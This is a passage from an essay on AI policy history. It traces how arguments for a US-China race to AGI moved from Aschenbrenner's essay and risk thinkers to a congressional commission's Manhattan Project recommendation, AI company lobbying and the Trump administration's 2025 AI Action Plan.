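Aschenbrenner's job had been controlling superhuman AI, and he took the risk of failure seriously. He thought the leading country might need to stop for six months during the intelligence explosion, or move a large share of its computing power from making AI more capable to making it safe. A country with a two-year lead could stop for six months and still be a year and a half ahead, while one with a two-month lead would end up four months behind. By this argument, anything that lengthens the lead also makes AI safer, provided the leader spends the time on safety.

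Aschenbrenner calls the usual alternative, a treaty, "fanciful". He argues that a government that understands AGI well enough to fear it will also understand that falling a few months behind could mean falling behind for good. This argument is close to the critics' charge against the risk thinkers.

He also thinks a treaty would be unstable. When the United States and the Soviet Union cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. If both had promised to have none, a secret programme to build a few would have been very valuable. He thinks AI is like the second case, since a country that secretly broke an agreement might reach superintelligence before anyone could respond.

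He therefore proposes bargaining with China once it is clear that the United States will win the race. The United States would offer China a guarantee of non-interference and a share of the benefits, in return for rules on safety and on who could have the technology. He compares this to the bargain behind nuclear non-proliferation. In a footnote, he concedes that the period before such a deal would be extremely dangerous, because everyone would have a strong incentive to disable their rivals' data centres before one country gained a permanent lead.

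Aschenbrenner thought Washington's most urgent task was to tighten security at the AI laboratories, because he expected their key secrets to leak within 12 to 24 months. He wanted companies to build their largest data centres in the United States rather than in foreign dictatorships that offered money, and to accept a duty to work with the armed forces and intelligence agencies. He called the chip export controls "incredibly prescient".

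A Manhattan Project for AGI appears only in the following chapter, *The Project*, and it is largely a prediction. Aschenbrenner recalls that few people listened to Szilard's early alarm about the bomb, and that the government acted only after experiments had persuaded most of the scientists. He expected the same sequence with AI, ending in a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He is roughly right about the history, since Einstein's letter led to little until British calculations showed that a bomb was practical.

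Many readers took the prediction as a demand. Dubach reads it as a call for the largest peacetime nationalisation of industry in American history, but also quotes Aschenbrenner saying he would "almost never advocate for heavy government involvement" in industry. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* describes him as both calling for the project and expecting it. The difference between predicting the project and calling for it matters for judging his influence, but probably mattered less to his readers. An official who hears that the government will inevitably take over AGI, and that the free world depends on America getting it first, doesn't need an explicit recommendation to see a case for the project.

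### A coalition of democracies

In October 2024 Dario Amodei proposed a similar strategy, which he called an "entente", in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mostly about how AI might end diseases and poverty. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly, and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and would share the benefits of AI with any country that supported the coalition. As more countries joined, the adversaries would become isolated, and eventually they would be better off giving up the contest and accepting the same bargain.

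Amodei would make offers to friendly and neutral countries at once and leave the adversaries until last, while Aschenbrenner would wait until victory was certain. But both wanted to secure the lead before the agreement. In 2017 Amodei had warned that a race with China could produce safety catastrophes. In 2024 he still worried about safety, but he now wanted the democracies to be well ahead. In January 2025 he added a version of Bostrom's feedback loop, writing that because AI can help make better AI, a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

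Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, replied within days in an essay called "The Hopium Wars". His institute had organised a 2023 open letter asking laboratories to pause their largest experiments. He argued that a race to AGI is a suicide race, not an arms race. The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but in his view nobody knows how to control AGI, so both countries lose if either builds it. The "hopium" is the hope that a short lead will be enough to solve the control problem, which researchers have barely begun to understand. He wanted each country to set safety standards for its own companies, out of self-interest, and to develop AI tools that people can control.

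In the worked example about two states deciding whether to race, Tegmark's position amounts to setting the prize, V, at 0, because the machines would get it. With the dangers at 12 and 14, a state whose rival holds back gets 10 from restraint and −12 from racing. If its rival races, it gets −12 from restraint and −14 from racing. It should hold back either way, so it needs neither trust nor a treaty. This works only if both governments agree with Tegmark about the prize. If one of them thinks it has even a fair chance of keeping control, V is no longer 0 for that government, and restraint again depends on trust.

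Tegmark and Amodei both take extreme risks from AI seriously, but by late 2024 they were publicly giving opposite advice. Tegmark wrote that the entente strategy was gaining support among people working on AI safety, as well as in national security and the technology industry. The strategy's name came from work at RAND, then run by Jason Matheny, CSET's first director. Some of the most influential risk thinkers were by then arguing for a race, with safety as one of their reasons, which makes it harder to defend the group by saying that they all opposed racing.

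### One recommendation out of 32

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, created in 2000, has twelve members and reports to Congress every year on how trade with China affects national security. *Repealing PNTR, Eliminating De Minimis Among China Commission Recommendations*, by trade lawyers at Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes the commission's stance on China as generally hardline.

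The commission made 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*, published on 19 November, and named ten as the most important. The first was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All twelve commissioners, from both parties, voted to approve the report.

The commission suggested that Congress authorise and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also suggested that the secretary of defence give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority in American defence procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before any others. The commissioners named no sum or deadline and did not mention safety in the recommendation.

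The call for an AGI Manhattan Project defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and added that such systems would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Garrison Lovely, the journalist who writes Obsolete, pointed out on the day of publication that these are different standards. A machine that only matched people would meet the first but not the second, which is closer to superintelligence. People running a programme with this definition as its goal could not tell when they had achieved it.

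Lovely also found only a handful of mentions of AGI in the 793-page report, all where the commission recommends racing to build it. The chapter that contains the recommendation, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, has about 26 pages on AI, followed by sections on quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries. The AI pages cover chips, cloud computing, data, drones, robot dogs and disinformation. They explain machine learning and generative AI, but not AGI.

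The commission found that the United States was ahead in most of the things AI depends on, and that China was unlikely to catch up at scale on the best AI chips by itself with existing technology. It cited the chairman of Alibaba, who had said that Chinese companies were at least two years behind. A commissioner might reasonably want to keep this lead, but the findings don't describe an emergency that would explain why the report's first recommendation is a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

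Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI." Lovely looked in the report for support for this premise and found none, and Helberg did not answer his request for comment. Lovely said he could not rule out a Chinese race, but he objected that a 300-word Reuters story, which far more people would read than the report, had repeated the claim without questioning it. He also listed technical mistakes, such as references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and a description of OpenAI as "a closed model".

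The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in a comment that Lovely added to his article, asked what the United States would do after winning the race to AGI. Other countries would then know that AGI was possible and have every reason to copy it within a year or two. Washington could use that time to attack their computers, try to buy them off, or enjoy the economic growth until they caught up. Aschenbrenner proposed offering China a deal at that point, but the commission recommended acquiring AGI without saying what to do afterward.

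### Where the idea came from

The fullest account of the recommendation's origin comes from Michael Kuiken, a commissioner who had been national security adviser to the Democratic Senate leader Chuck Schumer. In February 2025 he told Axios that he had proposed the idea to the other commissioners. He told them to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time and not to count on the intelligence agencies to warn them, so they should act decisively without waiting to find out.

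Kuiken's argument is more careful than Helberg's statement, because it requires only that China might be racing and that the United States might find out too late. The physicists of 1939 reasoned in much the same way about Germany. But no evidence could count against Kuiken's argument, since a lack of signs that China is racing could also mean that a secret programme has stayed hidden.

Axios asked Kuiken how he and his fellow commissioners had weighed the danger that people could lose control of AGI. He said that most people would rather the American government had it, and that he would take American democracy over the Chinese government "any day of the week". He added that there were risks along the way, which the country would have to confront. Most of his answer was about which government should control AGI. Critics say that officials turned an alarm about AI into an alarm about China,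 and Kuiken's reply is an example.

Neither he nor Randall Schriver, the commission's vice chair, who gave the interview with him, mentioned Aschenbrenner. Helberg didn't either in the remarks that Reuters published. The AI section of the commission's report quotes researchers from CSET, RAND and Carnegie by name but doesn't mention the essay. So there is no direct evidence that any of the twelve commissioners had read the essay.

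The essay appeared early enough to have influenced the commission's recommendation. The technology chapter draws on a hearing, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition*, which Helberg opened on 1 February 2024, four months before the essay was published. But the report was current to 11 October, and by then anyone in Washington interested in AI could have read the essay. Ivanka Trump, the former president's daughter, had recommended it to her millions of followers on X in September. The commission's recommendation has so little to do with the chapter beneath it that a commissioner probably brought the idea in from elsewhere, possibly that summer. Amodei's essay can't have been the source, because he published it on 11 October.

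But the commission's AGI recommendation leaves out most of what was distinctive about the essay. Aschenbrenner's first demand was to stop spies from stealing the laboratories' secrets, and the recommendation doesn't mention theft. It also omits his view that a few months could decide everything, and his plan to gain a lead that would allow time for safety, give up part of it if necessary, and end the race with a bargain. It shares with the essay the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project", the idea of a race, and a large role for private companies.

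Those ideas were older than the essay. The consultancy Gladstone AI, in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), says that people in Silicon Valley had talked about a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years before Aschenbrenner brought it into the mainstream. Gladstone had spent twelve months studying how to set one up, so it must have begun around the time the essay came out or slightly before. Haydn Belfield had warned against such a project in 2022. A commissioner with friends in the technology industry could have heard about the idea from them.

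The commission's reasons also sound more like its usual view of technology than like Bostrom's. In its chapter on emerging technologies, the commission says that whichever country leads in key technologies, especially those that reward the first mover, will tip the balance of power and benefit economically far into the century. It applies this to quantum computers and batteries as well as AI. Helberg likewise told Reuters that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change have often shifted the balance of power. Steam power and electricity did this without giving any country permanent control of the world.

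A year later the commission did warn of an irreversible lead, but in quantum computing. Its 2025 recommendations called for a national "Quantum First" goal by 2030 because "first-mover advantage could yield irreversible strategic consequences". A quantum computer might break the codes that protect most of the world's communications. The commission said it presumed that China was racing to build one and was probably hiding its best work. Kuiken had made the same argument about AGI. Risk thinkers had said little about quantum computers, so the commission evidently didn't need their influence to conceive of a secret Chinese race for a decisive technology.

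On the five tests of influence, the essay does well on timing and poorly on stated motive, and the evidence on access is only circumstantial. The commission's wording points to a general debate about AGI more than to Aschenbrenner in particular. If he had never written, the commission would probably still have asked for more money for AI and tighter controls on it, as it did for other technologies. The wider debate seems to have contributed the goal of acquiring AGI. A commission on trade with China would hardly have asked Congress to do that if people had not spent years insisting that AGI was possible and supremely important.

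### Who was to blame

The recommendation caused an argument among effective altruists, whose movement tries to work out how to do the most good and has supplied much of the money and staff for work on AI risk. One person wrote on the movement's online forum that they had cried all day about it. They said that an arms race was about the least safe way to build AGI, and that the movement had helped bring one about because important people had read Aschenbrenner's essay, he owed much of his influence and intellectual development to the movement, and one of its leading figures had mentored him.

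Another member disagreed, arguing that nobody had made Aschenbrenner write his chapter on China, that his mentors had surely not hoped for an arms race, and that most effective altruists opposed anything that could lead to a war between great powers. The member added that there would have been no atomic bomb without the physicists of the 1930s, but that this didn't make every physicist responsible for it, and doubted that better ethical norms among physicists would have stopped it.

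Both could be right, since they were answering different questions. The first asked whether the essay would have existed without the movement, and it very likely would not have. The second asked whether people who gave the opposite advice deserve blame for it. A movement can be a cause of something most of its members opposed, and Landau-Taylor's accusation depends only on the first question.

The argument then moved to export controls, a policy the movement could less easily disown. One participant said that controls alone were enough to start an arms race, because they are a declaration of hostility and push the two economies apart. This participant found it hard to see why anyone would support them without already expecting a race. Another recalled that people in the movement had celebrated the 2022 controls as their own success, and said this was one reason to expect the movement's future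 work on AI policy to do more harm than good. The person who had defended the movement was unsure whether controls alone amounted to an arms race. The 2022 controls are a better example for the critics than the commission is, because former CSET staff helped design the controls from inside the government, while Aschenbrenner's influence on the commission is a guess.

### What became of the recommendation

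Someone on the forum also asked how often Congress follows the commission's recommendations. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg said it often doesn't, but thought the incoming Trump administration might be more receptive. They were right about the second recommendation on the list, which was to end the rule that let parcels worth less than $800 into the country duty-free. The administration closed that exemption for goods from China in May 2025.

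The first item made less progress. Axios reported in February 2025 that the commissioners were still presenting the report to lawmakers and officials, but that Congress was busy with the budget. Nothing public suggests that Congress has since set up or funded the programme. In July 2025 *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* noted that the state was playing little part in AI development compared with its part in nuclear weapons and space travel. That November the administration launched the Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up research in government laboratories. The administration likened the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, but its declared purpose was scientific discovery.

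The commission seems to have dropped its call for an AGI programme. None of the public items among the top ten in its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* proposes one. The first is to create a single agency to enforce export controls and sanctions. Another would stop Chinese customers from buying advanced AI chips but let them rent computing power over the internet, where American companies could monitor how they used it. The second item is classified, and the public list discloses only that it concerns competition with China in advanced technology, so outsiders cannot check whether it concerns AGI.

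In March 2026 the commission's own staff published a paper that is hard to reconcile with Helberg's claim. In *Two Loops*, Luong repeats the 2024 definition of AGI, then explains that Chinese documents use the term usually translated as "AGI" differently, to mean AI with broad abilities. The policy behind the term has aims such as making factories more productive. In Luong's account, China expects to lead by spreading AI through its economy and improving it through use, rather than through a single breakthrough. She leaves open whether Beijing prefers this strategy or adopted it because it couldn't get enough chips.

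The recommendation's clearest effect was on the debate about racing. Supporters of a national project could now cite an official body, as Gladstone did, and opponents had a concrete proposal to argue against. *The Manhattan Trap* and *Superintelligence Strategy* came out within the next four months, and both argue against an American project of this kind.

Companies were funding AI infrastructure without money from Congress, so a government that wanted American companies to build AGI quickly had little reason to pay them to do so. In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres over four years. The New Atlantis called it a step towards Aschenbrenner's project and noted that the annual sum was roughly the same share of American GDP as the Manhattan Project took at its peak. Luong cites estimates that Microsoft, Amazon,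 Meta and Google together spent at least $350 billion on AI infrastructure and equipment in 2025, nearly three times Stargate's planned annual average.

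## How AI companies used the China argument

AI companies had been warning Washington about China for years before the commission asked for an AGI programme. The main alternative to the critics' account is that companies spread the race framing because it won them contracts, subsidies and freedom from regulation, and that they would have done so without the risk thinkers. A company that warns only of Chinese firms overtaking American ones didn't need the risk thinkers for that argument, which steelmakers and carmakers used about foreign competitors long before AI. The idea of a lead nobody can reverse, however, probably did come to companies from the risk thinkers, directly or indirectly.

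Much of the evidence comes from Yi-Ling Liu's article in Transformer. The publication's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funds the centre where Liu is a resident journalist. Critics accuse Coefficient Giving of helping to start the race, so it has an interest in seeing companies take the blame, although Liu does name it among the groups that appear to have shaped Biden's policy.

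### Altman's pitch to intelligence officials

In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. The New Yorker reported this in April 2026, and *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarises the story. When the officials asked for evidence, Altman reportedly replied, "I've heard things." He made similar claims at several meetings and promised proof, but never provided it. The officials looked for the project and found no sign of it, and one of them later called the claim a sales pitch.

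The national AI plan that China published in July 2017 was far from a crash programme to build AGI. Few people in government took AGI seriously then. But OpenAI, then a non-profit that Altman chaired jointly with Elon Musk, came out of circles worried about AI risk, where people talked about AGI constantly. According to Kanchwala, Altman stressed urgency and national competition to officials, while to people worried about safety he stressed the dangers and the need for countries to coordinate.

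The pitch seems to have failed, and OpenAI later got its billions from Microsoft. The officials had checked whether the rival was racing, as Belfield would advise. Seven years later, Kuiken urged his fellow commissioners to act without waiting for that kind of evidence.

Page Hedley, a policy adviser at OpenAI, reportedly proposed partnerships between laboratories to prevent an arms race, but the leadership resisted. Another proposal was to have countries such as China and Russia bid against each other for OpenAI's technology. Anyone who feared a Chinese lead seems unlikely to have considered this.

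### Facebook and its Chinese competitors

Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate in April 2018, after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Senator Orrin Hatch, who had just warned against overregulation, asked him which new laws would help. Zuckerberg suggested that companies explain simply how they use data and give users complete control over what they share. He added that companies should get special consent for sensitive features like face recognition, but that Americans must still be free to innovate or "we are going to fall behind Chinese competitors" (U.S. Senate, 2018).

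Transformer presents this as an attempt to head off regulation. Zuckerberg's position in the transcript is milder. He accepted a consent requirement in the same sentence and later told another senator that he was not against all regulation. He was blunter in his private notes, which a photographer captured when Zuckerberg left them on the table. If asked about breaking up Facebook, he planned to say that American technology companies were a key asset and that a break-up "strengthens Chinese companies", according to Bloomberg Law's *How Zuckerberg Planned to Rebut Questions About Facebook Breakup* (2018).

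He returned to the theme before Congress in July 2020, warning that China was exporting its own version of the internet and that there was no guarantee American values would win (Fortune, 2020). Google's Sundar Pichai spoke more vaguely of keeping America's "competitive technological edge". Meanwhile, Facebook was selling about $5 billion of advertising a year to businesses in China, according to analysts' estimates (Fortune, 2021).

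Facebook was using China as an argument against regulation more than four years before ChatGPT came out, and its argument did not involve AGI or a permanent lead. The results were mixed. Congress passed no general privacy law in the next few years, but in December 2020 the Federal Trade Commission sued to make Facebook sell Instagram and WhatsApp. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, has found the same rhetoric in debates about antitrust, privacy and industrial policy.

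### Selling AI to the Pentagon

Palantir, which makes software for armed forces and intelligence agencies, and Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI, wanted the Pentagon to buy more AI. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has argued that either America will own AI or China and Russia will. In July 2023 Alexandr Wang, then running Scale, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on developing AI tools, and called AI "China's Apollo project". Time reported that he and other witnesses pressed the armed forces to make better use of their data, which was Scale's line of business.

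Palantir has won contracts worth up to $10 billion and Scale a $249 million Pentagon deal, according to Transformer. But Scale won its deal in 2022, the year before Wang's testimony, and the Pentagon had published its larger AI budget request for 2024 four months before he spoke. The companies and others had also been making the case before then. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, many of whose members came from industry, called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI.

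Karp's demand that America "dominate" sounds a little like Bostrom, but Wang's argument is nearly the reverse of Bostrom's. Wang told the subcommittee that the country that "most rapidly and effectively" integrates new technology into warfare wins, an argument generals have also heard about aircraft, radar and computers. If so, a country could invent the technology second and still win.

Washington paid for an AI race against a foreign country decades before *Superintelligence* was published. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly out of fear that Japan would dominate AI. The AI Now Institute describes the programme as a failure even by its own standards.

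### Andreessen and the campaign against SB 1047

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, opposed AI safety regulation in a 2023 essay. He wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI" was China winning global dominance instead of the West, which implies that losing control of AI is a smaller risk. He described the same prize as the risk thinkers, or something close to it, but left out most of the danger they described. In the worked example, that combination makes racing the best choice. But American politicians had worried about Chinese dominance for years, so the wording alone doesn't show that he got the idea from Bostrom.

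He sometimes used the risk thinkers' comparisons when they suited him. Fortune (2024) reported that in March 2024 he compared AGI to the atomic bomb and argued that, by that standard, security at American laboratories was hopeless against Chinese spies. Aschenbrenner made the same complaint three months later.

In 2024, California's legislature debated SB 1047, the first American bill that would have made companies test powerful AI models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, that urged Californians to contact their representatives and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

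Newsom vetoed the bill, as the companies that opposed it wanted, but China was probably not the reason. His main stated objection was that the bill singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. A California governor also has reasons unrelated to China to worry about upsetting the technology industry. The website's warning was also about ordinary competition, in which a country can take the lead and lose it again. Many of the bill's strongest supporters feared a catastrophe from AI, so in this case a company was using the race with China as an argument against people concerned about AI risk.

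Meta took the argument to a larger audience in 2025 through the American Edge Project, an advocacy group it funds, which ran Facebook and television advertisements about the AI race. The group's chief executive, Doug Kelly, argued that differing state laws could let China surge ahead. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel with two Chinese scientists and called for international cooperation on AI. Kelly said that Chinese propagandists were trying to persuade Americans to stop building data centres, and that lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into it".

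### What companies asked of Trump

Wang attended Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and bought a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post the next day. It read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War" above a code linking to a letter with a five-point plan. The advertisement is hard to link to any particular decision. Trump had already chosen Michael Kratsios, a former Scale executive, as his science adviser, so Wang had little need for an advertisement to reach the White House.

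Less than two months later, Wang co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Hendrycks and Schmidt. The paper argued that a bid for dominance through superintelligence would invite sabotage. Wang may have seen no contradiction with the advertisement, because a country can try to win a contest for better weapons and markets without trying to be the first to build superintelligence. But the advertisement did not mention that winning could be dangerous.

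In March 2025 OpenAI sent the administration its suggestions for the AI Action Plan. By Transformer's count, the submission mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal. OpenAI asked for faster data centre construction, more government use of AI, and freedom to train on copyrighted work. It promised that American AI would prevail over "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI". Google wrote of a "global AI competition" that government policy would decide, and Anthropic cited China's efforts to build powerful AI with military uses, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) records.

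The administration's plan, published that July, promised to speed up AI infrastructure, buy more AI and discourage state AI laws. OpenAI had less success on copyright, which stayed with the courts. The OpenAI submission describes a contest between political systems, and its requests would make sense whether or not the first country to build AGI gained lasting control. In this respect, it draws less on the risk thinkers than Altman's 2017 pitch did.

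Companies also shaped what officials believed about the size of the American lead. OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan said the company had told senior officials, including members of the National Security Council, that it thought it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of a few months might be decisive, and officials were getting this estimate from a company with a lot to sell them. According to The Washington Times (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek then surprised both researchers and national security officials with models that rivalled American ones.

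In August 2025 OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It raised more than $100 million to support candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and oppose policies that would help China gain "global AI superiority". Meta set up two more, one to shape AI policy in California and the other to back candidates for state office. The three super PACs hadn't stopped state regulation by December 2026, when New York's RAISE Act, which makes large AI developers publish safety plans, was weeks from taking effect.

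### How much of the lead would safety rules cost?

If safety rules would make America lose the race, companies would have a good argument against them, whatever their motives. The blogger Scott Alexander tried to quantify this risk in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He accepts that there is a race and starts from the premise that America has about ten times as much computing power as China, which he thinks gives it a lead of one to two years.

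Under the safety laws Alexander considers, mainly the RAISE Act and California's SB 53, the largest companies must publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and check whether their models could help someone attack infrastructure or make biological weapons. METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run similar tests, spend perhaps $5 million and $15 million a year respectively. Alexander supposes that a big company would need $25 million for the tests and at least $25 billion to train its next model, so the tests would add about 0.1 per cent to the cost. People at AI laboratories told him that complexity, staff and delay would make it more like 1 per cent. He adds another 1 per cent for outside audits and chips that report their location. Together, these costs would reduce a lead of 10 to 1 to about 9.8 to 1.

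If a factor of 10 is worth one to two years, a factor of 1.02 is worth log₁₀(1.02) of that, so the loss is three to six days. Alexander compares this with the effect of selling China advanced chips, which the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates could cut America's advantage to about 2:1. On the same scale, a drop from 10:1 to 2:1 would lose America eight to seventeen months.

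Alexander supports these laws, and his calculation has a weakness. A rule that made a company hold back a finished model for three months could set it back three months, however little it spent on testing. He also estimated the cost of laws milder than SB 1047. But his conclusion would fail only if he were wrong by a very large factor. Even if safety rules doubled the cost of training, the loss would be about four to seven months, still less than the loss from selling the chips.

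Alexander does think some regulation could help China. A 2024 Colorado law against discrimination by algorithms requires schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI for decisions to carry out yearly assessments. He expects China to compete mainly by adopting AI quickly throughout its economy, and a law like Colorado's could discourage thousands of small American organisations from using AI at all. So the argument that regulation helps China sometimes has merit, but companies have used it against laws to which it barely applies.

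Safety rules might widen the US lead over China. California's SB 53 makes companies disclose how they protect unreleased models from theft, and chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle into China.

### Whether the executives believe it

Alexander accuses industry leaders of talking up the race when they want to avoid regulation and then selling China their best technology. His main example is Nvidia, which calls export controls "misguided" and argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Anthropic's Dario Amodei instead wants tighter controls because China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it built powerful AI first.

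Both positions could be sincere, because they rest on different ideas of the race. Selling chips to a rival makes sense if the race is for market share, since each sale adds to the seller's share, but not if the first country to build powerful AI will dominate for good. Alexander's charge of inconsistency is therefore strongest against anyone who warns of permanent Chinese dominance to defeat a safety bill and then supports the chip sales.

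Each company's position also suits its business. Nvidia sells chips, while Anthropic sells none and would gain if its Chinese competitors had fewer. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* makes a similar point about Amodei's January 2026 essay on the dangers of AI. Anthropic raised $30 billion seventeen days after he published it, and warnings that China is catching up make investing feel patriotic. The timing proves little, since Anthropic raises money often and had revenue and products to show investors. The article argues that even people who believe the warnings keep building, because a company that stopped would lose its staff to competitors and its value to investors. It considers this a bigger problem than hypocrisy.

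A financial interest doesn't necessarily show that somebody is insincere. Soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mostly in energy, chips and data centres, and it came to manage more than $1.5 billion. He now profits if governments and companies act on his essay, but people who bet on their own forecasts usually believe them, and he published his before he started the fund. Altman's 2017 pitch looks worse because he made a factual claim about China and couldn't support it when officials asked.

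### Where the two explanations merge

The companies that talk most about AGI grew out of the same circles as the warnings. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. Researchers alarmed by the pace of OpenAI's progress left to found Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy's founder and former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025. When Amodei asks for export controls, he is both lobbying for Anthropic and advising the government as a risk thinker, so his influence can't be attributed to lobbying or to risk warnings alone.

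The same officials were hearing from both groups. Transformer lists Amodei, CSET, RAND, Schmidt and the think tank Schmidt set up among those who seem to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking. Axios reported in January 2025 that Biden's senior aides talked about jobs and misinformation in public but kept returning in private to beating China to AI. By then, Pentagon contractors, think tanks and the companies building the models had all made that argument to them.

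The AI Now Institute argues that the risk warnings and the sales talk have the same effect. Both present AI as enormously powerful, which attracts investment and suggests that America must keep it out of Chinese hands. AI Now also thinks both are exaggerated, a view that AI's progress since 2025 has made much harder to defend. But its argument about their effect doesn't depend on that view, because any warning that AI could end civilisation implies that AI is extremely capable.

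Without the risk thinkers, Facebook would still have warned senators about Chinese competitors, and Palantir and Scale would still have wanted larger defence budgets. SB 1047 would not have existed, but its opponents would have used the China argument against some other law. But if Landau-Taylor is right about how the AI companies began, OpenAI and Anthropic might not have existed to lobby anyone.

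Alexander himself gives the critics some evidence. He tells the industry that people worried about superintelligence want America to win more than the industry does, because they have thought harder about what a dictator could do with superintelligence. To show that these people are useful, he cites a Washington Examiner article that credits effective altruists in Washington with some of the strongest bills for preserving American supremacy in AI.

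## The Trump administration's race policy from 2025

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Three days later he signed an order that made American dominance in AI national policy and told his advisers to write a plan for achieving it. Yet several of the officials in charge of this policy thought that AGI was a long way off and that no country would gain a permanent lead by building it first.

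### DeepSeek and the repeal

On the day of the repeal, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasoned through problems step by step and came close to OpenAI's best public model at the time. Anyone could download it. Transformer reports that David Sacks, Trump's AI czar, said R1 proved Trump right, because Biden had "hamstrung" American companies with his order without asking whether China would do the same.

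R1 can't have caused the repeal, which the Republican platform had promised six months earlier, but it made the repeal much easier to defend. In 2017 Altman could offer intelligence officials no evidence of a Chinese AGI project, whereas in 2025 anyone could try a Chinese model nearly as good as the American ones, which could alarm even officials who had never read Bostrom.

R1's implications for chip policy were less clear. DeepSeek had trained the underlying model on H800s, which Nvidia designed to fall just outside the 2022 limits. Supporters of export controls could argue that Washington had closed that gap a year too late, while opponents could argue that Chinese engineers had learned to manage with less computing power because of the controls. R1 also suggested that a rival with fewer chips could stay within months of the leaders, which counted against the expectation of a decisive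 advantage.

### What the Action Plan means by dominance

In July 2025, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which opens by stating that the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". It adds that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. So the country with the most AI in use wins, even if it was not the first to build a particular system. The plan compares this to the space race, which America won without stopping the Soviet Union from flying in space for another two decades.

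The terms "AGI" and "superintelligence" do not appear in the plan. The passage closest to Bostrom is a quotation from Trump on the first page, which calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". But Trump was talking about technology in general, and his administration uses the word "dominance" freely. In February 2025, for example, he set up a National Energy Dominance Council, where the word does not imply permanent rule over other countries.

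Most of the plan aims to remove obstacles for companies. It says agencies with money to spend on AI should consider how strictly a state regulates it and may give less to strict states. The government would review the Federal Trade Commission's Biden-era investigations for anything that burdened AI companies. Data centres would get faster environmental permits and the use of federal land. The administration considered slow adoption, especially by large organisations, a bigger obstacle than any lack of good models, and it wanted hospitals, factories and the armed forces to use AI much more.

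The plan contains no government project to build a frontier model. Its military measures include data centres that could withstand attacks by foreign states and agreements giving the Pentagon priority access to private computing power in an emergency. Under the plan, intelligence agencies would also collect information on foreign frontier AI projects, as Belfield had advised anyone to do before joining a race.

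The risk thinkers' ideas are easiest to recognise in the plan's sections on safety. The plan acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It proposes government research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and on AI control, which covers methods for using a model safely even if it can't be trusted. It also directs a Commerce Department centre to test how useful leading models are for cyberattacks and for making biological or nuclear weapons. Risk thinkers had asked for all of this. The administration's main reason for the interpretability research was that the armed forces can't rely on systems they can't predict.

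### Winning as market share

Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior adviser on AI, wanted the world to run on the American "stack" of chips, AI models and the software built on those models. A country that buys Nvidia's chips trains its engineers to use Nvidia's software, which gives its companies a reason to buy more Nvidia chips. If it starts with Huawei, China gets the customers and the influence over standards. One of the three executive orders that came with the Action Plan created an American AI Exports Program to sell the full stack abroad, as Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* explains.

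In August 2025, Sacks rejected the prediction that the leading model would improve itself, leave the others behind and become a superintelligence. He wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" in a post reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025). He said that the best models performed about equally well, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were specialising in different things. Krishnan went further and called the idea of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong".

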